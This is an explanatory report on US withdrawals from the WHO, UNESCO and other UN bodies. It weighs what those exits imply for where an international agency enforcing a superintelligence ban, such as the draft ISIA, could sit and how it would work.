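# United States withdrawals from UN bodies and the viability of a UN-hosted AI halt agency

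## What an AI halt agency would do and where it could sit

The United States took a leading part in founding the United Nations (UN) in 1945 and has historically paid more than any other country towards many UN bodies. Since 2025 it has been withdrawing from parts of the UN system. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *United Nations Issues* (2026), President Trump ordered withdrawal in February 2025 from the UN Human Rights Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN relief agency for Palestinian refugees. In January 2026 he told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN entities. At the end of September 2026, the United States was more than $4 billion behind on its UN dues. It has also rejected global control of AI.

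These departures bear on a proposal for a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across cognitive tasks. Some people who work on the dangers of AI want this treaty because they expect that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The ban would need an international organization, called a "halt agency" here, to verify that governments and companies comply and to enforce it. Many of the leading AI developers are American companies, so the agency's inspectors would need access to data centers under the jurisdiction of a government that has been withdrawing from international bodies. Could a halt agency inside the UN work without the United States, and would an organization founded by its own treaty outside the UN do any better? The answers depend largely on what the agency's daily work involves and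 what "inside the UN" means in law.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

One design detailed enough to show the work involved is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Its drafters acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, that their numbers are guesses, and that in practice governments would probably divide the work among several treaties. The draft is best read as a list of the jobs a halt would create, with one suggestion for who should do them.

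The draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because no inspector could safely test for this, the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without the agency's authorization is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual aim.

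The draft sets its limits by the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers through an enormous quantity of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one addition or one multiplication is one operation. The draft bans every training run above 1e24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and bans further training of an existing model above 1e23. A government must report a training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP to the ISIA before it starts, submit the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency may extend that period without limit. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the half-trained model and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Developers need no permission for runs below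 1e22 FLOP.

These ceilings would hold training well below the level the industry has already reached. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes the same thresholds, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5e24, so the ban would have covered both. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in California, cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 1e25 FLOP, ten times the limit.

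An agency cannot observe computation from outside a building, but it can find chips, so the draft caps private hardware as well as training. Any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed must be kept at a site that the government has declared to the ISIA. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second, the speed of one H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia makes for AI work. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

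Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft permits without declaration, perform about 1.6e16 operations per second at full speed. Such a cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 1e22 FLOP in about a week and the prohibited 1e24 FLOP after two years of continuous running. Real clusters run below their peak speed, so both would take longer. Owners of small clusters could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but they would struggle to break the ban unless they linked several clusters, which the draft also forbids.

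These rules create a lot of routine work. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government must find and list all its larger clusters, move them into declared sites, and send the agency a register with serial numbers, and it must renew the register every 90 days. It must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead so that the agency can watch. Inspectors must be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The ISIA continuously checks what the chips at these sites are doing, using resident inspectors, sealed cameras, power measurements, or re-runs of declared work on its own machines. If it cannot tell permitted use from forbidden training, the operator must switch the hardware off. The agency also tracks new chips from the factory to the data center, and plants that it cannot monitor must stop making them.

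The draft would also ban research that improves the methods behind frontier models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 1e22 FLOP would match today's run of 1e24 after a little over four years, making the ceilings useless. A division of the ISIA would decide which research is banned and which may continue under supervision. Its staff could interview researchers and work as auditors inside risky organizations. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to verify, since a new algorithm doesn't require a building that satellites could photograph.

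The draft handles suspected cheating with challenge inspections, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party may request one, and if the agency's council agrees, the country being inspected must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

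### Votes, dues and exit

Three organs run the ISIA. The Conference of the Parties, in which every party has one vote, meets at least yearly, sets policy and adopts the budget. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. An Executive Council of 15 members sits between the two. Five of its seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom), and the conference elects the other ten by region for two-year terms.

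The council has the same membership as the Security Council but no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, so eight of the 15 members can send inspectors into an American data center even if all five permanent members object. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, as does granting an exemption for something like medical AI. A quorum is also two thirds, or ten members. Because ten seats are elected, the council could on paper meet and vote with all five permanent members absent. In an emergency, the Director-General alone can tighten the computing thresholds for 30 days, after which the council must confirm the change by majority.

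Changes to the treaty's main text, however, need the acceptance of every party. Even an amendment that the council recommends fails if a single party rejects it within 90 days. One government could therefore block any change to the inspection rules, even if it could never stop an inspection.

All parties pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's own, within a floor and a ceiling set by the council. Under the UN's present scale, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States owes 22% of the core budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. An ISIA that used the same shares would get more than 40% of its money from the United States and China. If the United States did not join, the other parties' dues would have to rise by about 28% to cover its share, and China would owe more than a quarter of the total. The draft contains no penalty for a party that does not pay, so other parties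 could only complain under the general article on disputes.

That article sets out a fast process with no role for a court. A party with a complaint notifies the other side, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. If doubt remains, the council takes over and can demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These can go as far as sabotage and air strikes on AI facilities, and any party may take them as a last resort against any state building superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed.

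The UN appears in only four places in the draft. Five seats are reserved for the permanent members of the Security Council, and the UN's scale of dues serves as a template for the agency's. The draft cites Article 51 of the Charter, on self-defense, to justify Protective Actions. It also lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps a government should normally try before resorting to force. Nothing in the draft makes the ISIA part of the UN or provides for an agreement between the two, and the agency answers to its own parties.

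On the question of US participation, the draft treaty's largest gap is that it has no entry-into-force condition, the clause in most treaties that sets which or how many states must ratify before the text binds anyone. Several of its deadlines nevertheless run from the day of entry into force. The reserved seats suggest that the drafters expect all five powers to join, and the draft does not say who would fill the empty seat if one of them, such as the United States, never did. It also leaves the details of the council to an unwritten annex.

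The terms for leaving are far more explicit. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a familiar condition in arms control. During that year, under the ISIA's supervision, it must either ship its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad into the agency's control or make them unusable. After it leaves, it remains a lawful target for Protective Actions. A government that quit the ISIA would, if it kept its word, give up its AI industry, whereas one that quit the WHO lost a vote and stopped paying dues. Scher and colleagues, whose own draft has the same clause, acknowledge finding no real precedent for it. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The clause would deter a government mainly if it feared the other parties.

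### A coalition of two, and a plan in phases

The agreement proposed in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, who form MIRI's technical governance team, keeps nearly all of the technical mechanisms but changes who holds power. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the counterpart of the ISIA's secretariat. Only the council can amend the agreement, and only its members pay dues. Other states may join the coalition and submit suggestions, which the council need not adopt.

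The two governments are also mainly responsible for verification. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any training run above 1e22 FLOP in writing before it can begin. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered, and each government also runs its own checks through its intelligence services. Scher and colleagues reason that neither government would trust an international staff with a question of survival, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can change quickly when the technology does.

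Their case for starting with these two powers rests partly on lead times. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide ban, and think the two governments are strong enough to draw or push others into it. They say that no agreement is viable unless both countries are party to it, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. One possible path they sketch begins modestly with a joint declaration on responsible AI, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits.

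The other members of the ISIA can therefore outvote the United States, while the coalition can take no positive decision without it. An American exit would also remove half of the coalition's founding council and the American share of its budget, and the coalition draft has no rule for a council with one member left. However, a government that dislikes foreign majorities has much less to fear from the coalition. A body that Washington would join is arguably worth more than one that could survive its absence, but only as long as Washington wants a halt.

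*A Narrow Path*, a plan from 2024, follows a different order. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote it and presented it as a plan to survive superintelligence in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of institutions, laws and policies that countries should adopt immediately, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems and a licensing requirement for models above a certain size. Miotti and his co-authors expect these measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions robust enough to withstand rogue projects and rivalry between great powers. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", humanity develops the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. The plan also includes a body called GUARD, which one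 reader on the forum LessWrong interpreted as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors.

The phased plan does not tie its international institutions to the UN or to a founding pair of states. It calls for a coordinated response that no single country imposes on the rest. It would still require early action from Washington, because Phase 0 consists largely of national measures, which would have to bind companies under American law before any international institution existed to check on them.

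Another option is to have no new central agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and suggests that a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, should oversee audits above a computing threshold and have authority to pause development. Such a network could use staff and laboratories that governments already have. But the network would stop a training run only if the national institute was willing to act against a company in its own country.

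### Four legal homes

Putting an AI agency "in the UN" can mean several things, with quite different consequences for matters such as funding. UN bodies receive assessed and voluntary contributions. Members agree on a formula for assessed contributions, and each accepts a legal duty to pay its share when it joins. For the UN's regular budget, which covers staff and running costs and came to $3.45 billion in 2026, the formula is based on national income and other economic data, and members revise it every three years. Governments can reduce or end voluntary contributions whenever they like, and often tie them to a particular purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that the UN's funds and programs, such as the children's fund UNICEF, depend on voluntary money. The distinction matters for an inspectorate because a government that dislikes an inspection could cut a voluntary payment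 the next day without breaking any rule. It could also withhold an assessed payment, but it would then be in arrears.

The veto also causes confusion. The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for keeping international peace. Any one of its five permanent members can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it, even if the other fourteen support it. The veto exists only in the Security Council, not in the General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, or in the agencies' governing bodies. In practice, it has a little influence beyond the Council, because the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and the Secretary-General picks the heads of the funds and programs.

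A halt agency could take one of four forms.

| Placement | Who can create it | Who pays | Can a Security Council veto stop it? | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN organ (a council, fund or panel without its own treaty) | The General Assembly by vote, or the Security Council by resolution | UN members through assessed dues, donors through voluntary gifts, or both | No, if the Assembly creates it; yes, if the Security Council does | It gives up its seat, stops attending or stops paying, and remains in the UN |
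| Specialized agency (such as the WHO) | States that adopt its founding treaty, plus an agreement with the UN | Its own members, through its own assessed budget and voluntary gifts | No | As the agency's constitution and the member's own terms of joining allow |
| Treaty organization with a UN agreement (such as the International Atomic Energy Agency) | States that adopt its founding treaty, plus a cooperation agreement | Its own members | Not its creation or its inspections, but any sanctions it seeks from the Security Council | Under its treaty's withdrawal clause |
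| Body with no UN link | Any two or more states | Whoever the founders agree on | No, though a veto can still block UN sanctions in its support | As the founding text provides |

A UN organ is the quickest to set up, and a majority in the General Assembly could create one over American opposition. But the Assembly can only recommend such things to governments, so the organ could study, report and convene but could not oblige a country to open its data centers. That is far from what the ISIA would do. The Security Council does have the power to compel. After the Gulf War of 1991 it created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had no say. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a mandate, including the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. A UN organ with power over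 data centers would therefore need Washington's consent.

The UN's search for consensus is also a problem. Analysts at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, warn that it can reduce an AI agreement to the terms that the least willing countries will accept. Others have made the same criticism of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. A ban with numerical thresholds would be easy to weaken in this way.

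A specialized agency is not subject to the veto because it is created by a separate treaty. The Congressional Research Service counts 15 such agencies, each legally independent, with its own constitution, members and budget. The United States still belongs to 11 of them. A country can quit one and stay in the UN. But the treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a specialized agency for AI would have no rights in a country that declined to join.

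The same limit applies to a treaty organization outside the UN, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that even a looser link to the UN can help with enforcement. The IAEA belongs to the wider UN system without being a UN body, and it has its own statute, which a conference at UN headquarters adopted in 1956. More than a decade later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspecting the treaty's parties. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country, as it did with Iran and North Korea. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or a friend, but its veto does not let it block the inspections.

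Neither the ISIA draft nor the MIRI draft proposes a UN-hosted agency. Under its current text, the ISIA would be a treaty organization outside the UN, though it could later sign a cooperation agreement like the IAEA's. The MIRI coalition comes closest to a body with no UN link. It most resembles the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side checked the other without international staff.

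All four forms would have to deal with Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but has no seat in the UN. An agency open only to UN members would have no standing in Taiwan's chip factories. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA has already faced this problem, since Taiwan is not currently a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear facilities. It does so under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

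## The American exit from the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to disease outbreaks, sets guidelines for hundreds of health conditions and gives technical help to poorer countries. The United States helped found it in 1948 and was its largest funder for decades. The WHO is a specialized agency, so its experience since 2025 gives some idea of how a halt agency with the same legal form might fare if the United States left. The comparison is limited because the WHO mostly advises governments and has no inspection powers comparable to the ISIA's.

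### Two notices

Donald Trump has tried twice to take the United States out of the WHO. He halted American funding in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that July his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, notified the UN that the United States would withdraw on July 6, 2021. *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (Salaam-Blyther, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020), a report to Congress, puts American payments by then at $58.3 million of an estimated $120.5 million in dues for the year. The State Department planned to put the other $62.2 million towards the UN's regular budget, but still offered the WHO up to $108 million in voluntary funding for polio, influenza and a few other programs. Joe Biden retracted the notice when he became president in January 2021, before it took effect.

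Trump began a second attempt to withdraw from the WHO on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with the White House's *Executive Order 14155* (2025). The order paused all funding, recalled American staff and directed officials to find other partners to take over the WHO's activities. Another order two weeks later began a review of all American memberships in international organizations. This time, no change of president interrupted the year of notice for the WHO withdrawal.

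The UN Secretary-General's formal notice, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2025), records that Washington gave notice on January 22, 2025, with effect on January 22, 2026. The Secretary-General is the depositary of the WHO's constitution and keeps the official record of who has joined or left. The US Department of Health and Human Services also dates the exit to January 22, 2026. The Congressional Research Service gives January 1, 2026, which appears to be a mistake.

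The administration's main complaint was the WHO's conduct during the pandemic. HHS accused the WHO of declaring an emergency too late, praising China despite signs that Beijing was suppressing information, being slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and failing to reform itself after the pandemic. In the executive order, the administration also complained that the WHO demanded unfairly high payments from the United States. WHO (2026) replied that the withdrawal "makes both the United States and the world less safe". It conceded that no organization or government had got everything right, but said it had shared its information quickly and had never recommended lockdowns or mask mandates.

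Some of the criticism is fair. The WHO once advised people against wearing masks, and it did not officially drop its claim that COVID-19 wasn't airborne until 2024, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. The complaint about money has weakened. In 2020 the United States owed 22% of the WHO's dues and China 12%. The WHO now bases its dues on the UN scale for 2025–2027, under which China's share is 20%.

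### The condition of 1948

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. Bosi (2026) explains in *Can the US Leave the WHO?* that the drafters left one out on purpose because they thought protecting health required a lasting commitment from every country. The drafters discussed withdrawal only for members that could not accept an amendment. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and neither is easy to show for the WHO.

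Congress was uneasy about joining an organization the United States could not leave, so it attached a condition to the 1948 joint resolution approving membership. The condition, still in the U.S. Code under *Withdrawal from Organization on one-year notice*, reserves a right to withdraw after a year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". President Truman accepted membership on these terms. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all WHO members, approved them unanimously, which gave the United States a right to leave that no other member has.

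The United States gave the notice but did not pay its dues. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that it owed $260.6 million when the year ended, half for 2024, when Biden was still president, and half for 2025. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis from the same month, gives a much lower figure of at least $133 million, about $65 million for each year. The WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020) shows that it bills the United States in two nearly equal parts, one in dollars and one in Swiss francs, so the lower figure probably covers only the dollar half.

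Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the missing payment. Just Security argues that payment is a condition of leaving, so the United States is still legally a member. Its best evidence is a 1947 Senate hearing where the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee explained that the United States would have to pay that year's dues if it left, to avoid abruptly disrupting the WHO's finances. In Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a State Department official denied that the statute requires any payment before withdrawal. The wording favors the first reading, because the proviso qualifies the right to leave. However, it does not define the "current fiscal year", which could be the year of the notice or the year of the exit, though this matters little while the United States refuses to pay for either.

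Whether the president can leave the WHO without Congress is a separate dispute within American law. Congress approved membership, and Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, argues in Fortune (2026) that only Congress can end it. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025) describes the president's authority to withdraw alone as unclear. Gostin nevertheless told Michigan Public (2026) that he saw nothing to stop Trump, since no lawsuit was pending and Congress was not trying to intervene.

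### A member in arrears

The WHO's members were slow to take a position. In January 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, sent them a report arguing that they need not accept the American exit as binding until the United States paid its dues. The Executive Board, which has 34 members and prepares the Assembly's business, met two weeks later and gave no guidance. Israel was the only board member to speak on the matter, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026), and said the exit had taken effect and needed no further discussion. China, which was not on the board, said it was astonished that so many governments had kept silent.

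Under the WHO's rules, the Assembly can suspend the vote of any country whose arrears reach two full years of dues. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that in May a committee of all the members agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid. The same resolution listed nine developing countries with arrears. Only a member can lose its vote, and Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, took the decision to mean that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal.

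The members were just as cautious with Argentina, which announced its departure in 2025 and had no special right to leave. The WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025) records that the UN's lawyers declined to decide whether the notice was valid and referred the question to the Assembly. In May 2026, the Assembly took note of the notice and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

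This vagueness has let countries return before. In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union and six of its allies announced that they were leaving, and the WHO listed them as inactive members. All seven had returned by 1956 without reapplying, and they paid only 5% of their missed dues, according to Think Global Health. On the same terms, the United States could settle its $260.6 million for about $13 million. If the WHO had accepted the withdrawal, a future president who wanted to return might have needed the Senate's consent or a new law. Congress could still object to a return, even though the WHO has left that option open.

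The WHO cannot make Washington pay, however. Its main penalty is suspending the vote, and Bosi doubts that this will sway a government that has already stopped taking part. The WHO could not collect even a few hundred million dollars under exit terms that Congress itself had written. The ISIA draft would require far more of a departing member, which would have to give up its large chip clusters under supervision. To enforce such terms against the United States, an agency would need other governments willing to impose heavy penalties on the country.

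### Money and staff

Before the exit, the United States supplied about 18% of the WHO's total funding. American dues averaged $111 million a year and voluntary contributions about $570 million, according to HHS, which does not specify the years. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower voluntary average of $237 million for fiscal years 2012 to 2024. By either figure, most of the American money was voluntary. The administration stopped both kinds of payment, even though the legal duty to pay dues gave the WHO a claim on the United States.

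The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to 林's 2026 article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. The WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025, and an internal document obtained by Reuters put losses from layoffs and voluntary departures at 2,371, about a quarter. It also halved its senior management team. Even after these cuts, the WHO was about $1 billion short of its two-year budget in January 2026.

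The American exit probably explains most, but not all, of this damage. Other governments also reduced their contributions, and the WHO's *Audited financial statements 2025 (A79/14)* mention both lower donor funding and unpaid dues from several members.

No other country has replaced the American money. China is now the largest contributor of dues, but its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). At the Assembly in May 2025, a Chinese vice premier promised an additional $500 million over five years. 林 reports that 17 months later there was no record of any payment. This report comes from Taiwanese media, which may be biased against Beijing, but even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would cover less than a sixth of what HHS says the United States used to give.

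The WHO had already begun to rely less on voluntary contributions. In 2022, its members agreed to raise their dues (Cullinan and Fletcher, 2025, *Finances to Dominate WHO Executive Board Meeting After US Withdrawal Notice*). The increase raised the part of the American bill payable in dollars from $65 million for 2025 to more than $77 million for 2026. The WHO sent the 2026 bill even though the United States had announced its departure. As long as the WHO treats the United States as a member, it keeps assigning more than a fifth of its dues to a government that will not pay them. The Assembly could divide the American share among the other members, but the WHO would then find it harder to maintain that the United States had never left.

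### Rules, data and field work

The WHO's members kept making rules without the United States. In May 2025, four months after the American notice, the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty meant to improve the response to future pandemics. *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* (2025), from PAHO, the WHO's regional organization for the Americas, called that year's meeting historic. The members left one of the hardest parts for an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines and treatments. They were still negotiating the annex in January 2026, and Washington had given up most of its influence over the text by staying away.

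The agreement shows that governments can conclude a major treaty while the United States is leaving the organization that hosts it. But it places no duties on the United States or on vaccine makers subject to American law. A pandemic treaty is still useful without them, because each country that reports an outbreak early helps the rest. A ban on superintelligence would be much less useful, since a single developer outside it could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

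The WHO also continued to produce technical guidance. The Assembly of May 2026 was the first the United States ever missed. Delegates adopted more than 20 decisions and 13 resolutions, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. One revised the WHO's code on recruiting health workers from abroad for the first time in 16 years. This kind of work needs meetings and a small expert staff, and depends little on any one country's laboratories.

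Outbreak monitoring depended much more on American agencies. American officials had worked inside the WHO and belonged to its laboratory networks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, hosted one of its collaborating centers. The administration recalled all of its staff and contractors and suspended or ended what HHS describes as hundreds of joint activities. The WHO lost their expertise, and the United States lost information, including foreign data that can give early warning of a pandemic. When the exit took effect, administration officials acknowledged that they had not yet decided how to replace that data.

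Flu vaccine planning shows how unclear the break was in practice. Each year the WHO brings scientists together to compare circulating strains and decide which ones the next vaccine should target. The Independent concluded that the American withdrawal from technical groups seemed to cover this one. However, CDC scientists had taken part in 2025 after the withdrawal notice, and a senior HHS official told reporters that limited participation might continue in February 2026. The US government had reason to keep this link even if it wanted no other ties to the WHO, because American vaccine makers use the results.

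The damage to field work is harder to measure. When the exit took effect, public health experts warned that it could cripple the campaign to eradicate polio, programs for mothers and children, and the search for new viruses. At the Assembly four months later, delegates raised the alarm about staff cuts and a large shortage of emergency funds, according to Health Policy Watch. These warnings come from people who know the work well, but they do not show how many outbreaks the WHO has missed or how many people have gone without care.

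### Bilateral agreements

The United States has turned to agreements with individual countries in place of the WHO. In their joint statement *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization (WHO)*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to protect Americans through "direct, bilateral, and results-driven partnerships". By January 2026 the United States had signed about 15 of these agreements, mostly with African governments and worth an estimated $16 billion. This is far more than anything it gave the WHO, but much of the money may replace older aid programs, since the agreements also followed the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

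Gostin doubts that the United States can reach agreements with more than a couple dozen countries. He points out that scientists first detect many new viruses in China, which is unlikely to sign an agreement, and that governments facing heavy American tariffs may not want to send their data. The WHO collects information from nearly every country, including ones hostile to each other. With 15 or even 25 partners, the United States would lack agreed access to data from most of the world.

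Some of the WHO's critics have proposed replacing it with a new agency. In 2025, the administration reviewed a proposal to instead press for reforms and seek American leadership of the existing WHO. The administration went ahead with the exit, and a senior health official said in January 2026 that the United States had no plans to rejoin or even to attend as an observer.

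## UNESCO: three American exits and two returns

In 1945 the United States became a founding member of UNESCO, the UN's specialized agency for education, science and culture. It has since left twice, rejoined twice and given notice of a third exit. UNESCO therefore has far more experience than the WHO of working without its largest contributor. Its members agreed on a set of principles for AI during the second American absence.

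| President | Notice | Legal effect | Main reasons given | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | December 28, 1983 | December 31, 1984 | Politicization, hostility to a free press and free markets, overspending | October 1, 2003, under George W. Bush |
| Trump, first term | October 12, 2017 | December 31, 2018 | Unpaid American dues, need for reform, bias against Israel | July 2023, under Biden |
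| Trump, second term | July 22, 2025 | December 31, 2026 | "Divisive" causes, the UN's development goals, Palestinian membership | |

### When an exit takes effect

UNESCO's original constitution had no withdrawal clause. Members added one in 1954, after Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had walked out. Under Article II of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a member leaves by notifying the Director-General, and the notice takes effect on December 31 of the following year. The wait is therefore about one year if a government gives notice in late December and almost two if it gives notice in early January.

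The State Department announced the third exit on July 22, 2025, in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural* (Bruce, 2025). The statement, reproduced in NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO*, cites Article II and says the withdrawal takes effect on December 31, 2026, with full membership until then. Some summaries date the exit to the announcement. The Congressional Research Service briefing on the UN system, for example, says that the United States withdrew in July 2025, so its count of 11 American memberships in specialized agencies is one too low until the end of 2026.

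The date also affects what the United States owes, because UNESCO adopts two-year budgets and all three American notices took effect midway through a budget period. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* reprints documents from the 1985 dispute over this. Four lawyers advising the Director-General concluded, with one dissent, that the United States owed dues for the second year too, because the debt arose when the members adopted the budget. Secretary of State George Shultz had written that UNESCO owed the United States money. McHugh's *UNESCO Membership* (2003) reports that UNESCO eventually accepted $25.4 million as full payment. A 1995 amendment would charge a departing member only for its time in the organization and lengthen the notice to 24 months, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect. UNESCO could therefore claim American dues for 2027.

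### The first absence

The Reagan administration's complaint about the press was about a campaign by developing countries, which argued that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news. Some proposals called for licensing journalists, though UNESCO never adopted them. The administration also objected that the United States was the largest contributor to UNESCO's budget but could not control it. A budget increase passed in 1982 even though, by the State Department's count, the countries that opposed it or abstained paid 85% of the dues. The ISIA's conference could outvote its main funders in the same way.

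After leaving, the United States kept an observer mission in Paris and took part in some programs voluntarily. A country that quits UNESCO can remain in treaties negotiated there, such as the World Heritage Convention, and can keep its seat on the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, whose work includes tsunami warning. The Director-General objected in 1985 that the remaining members would pay for staff whose services the departed country could use for free.

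The United States planned to redirect the $47 million it would have given UNESCO to similar work through 18 other agencies. The National Academy of Sciences looked for a substitute for UNESCO's science programs and found no single organization that could run them all. American scientific and educational groups later complained that the replacements had too little money.

Meanwhile, UNESCO got a new Director-General in 1987, and his successor, who arrived in 1999, cut the staff by a quarter. The State Department recommended rejoining in 1993, but Bill Clinton said in 1995 that the budget did not allow it. George W. Bush announced the return in 2002, in the General Assembly speech in which he sought support over Iraq. The exit may have hastened the reforms, but the United States did not return until ten years after the State Department recommended it.

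### The funding ban of 2011

Congress first cut off UNESCO's money in 1974, after the members had passed three resolutions condemning Israel. That law let payments resume once the president certified that UNESCO had taken steps to correct its political actions, which Gerald Ford later did. Two laws from the 1990s gave the president no such choice. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a report from 2014, sets out their terms:

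- A 1990 law bars funds for the UN or any specialized agency that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) the same standing as member states.
- A 1994 law bars contributions to any "affiliated organization of the United Nations" that admits as a state a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

Neither law affected UNESCO until its members voted on Palestine. Any UN member has a right to join UNESCO, but a state outside the UN needs a recommendation from the Executive Board and two thirds of the votes in the General Conference of all members. The PLO applied in 1989, and UNESCO put off the question for 22 years. On October 5, 2011, the board recommended admission by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. On October 31, the conference approved admission by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions. The United States voted against admission both times but had no veto.

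American payments then stopped, leaving UNESCO $72 million short by the end of the year. Barack Obama opposed Palestinian membership but wanted to keep paying. He included nearly $80 million for UNESCO in each of his next two budget proposals and asked Congress for the power to waive the bans, but Congress did not grant it. In November 2013, with two years of dues unpaid, the United States lost its vote in the General Conference but kept its seat and vote on the board.

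The bans may not be entirely secure in law. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* that only the president can decide which foreign states the United States recognizes. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from UNESCO, Citing Anti-Israel Bias* (2018) notes that the effect of this ruling on spending laws tied to recognition remains unclear.

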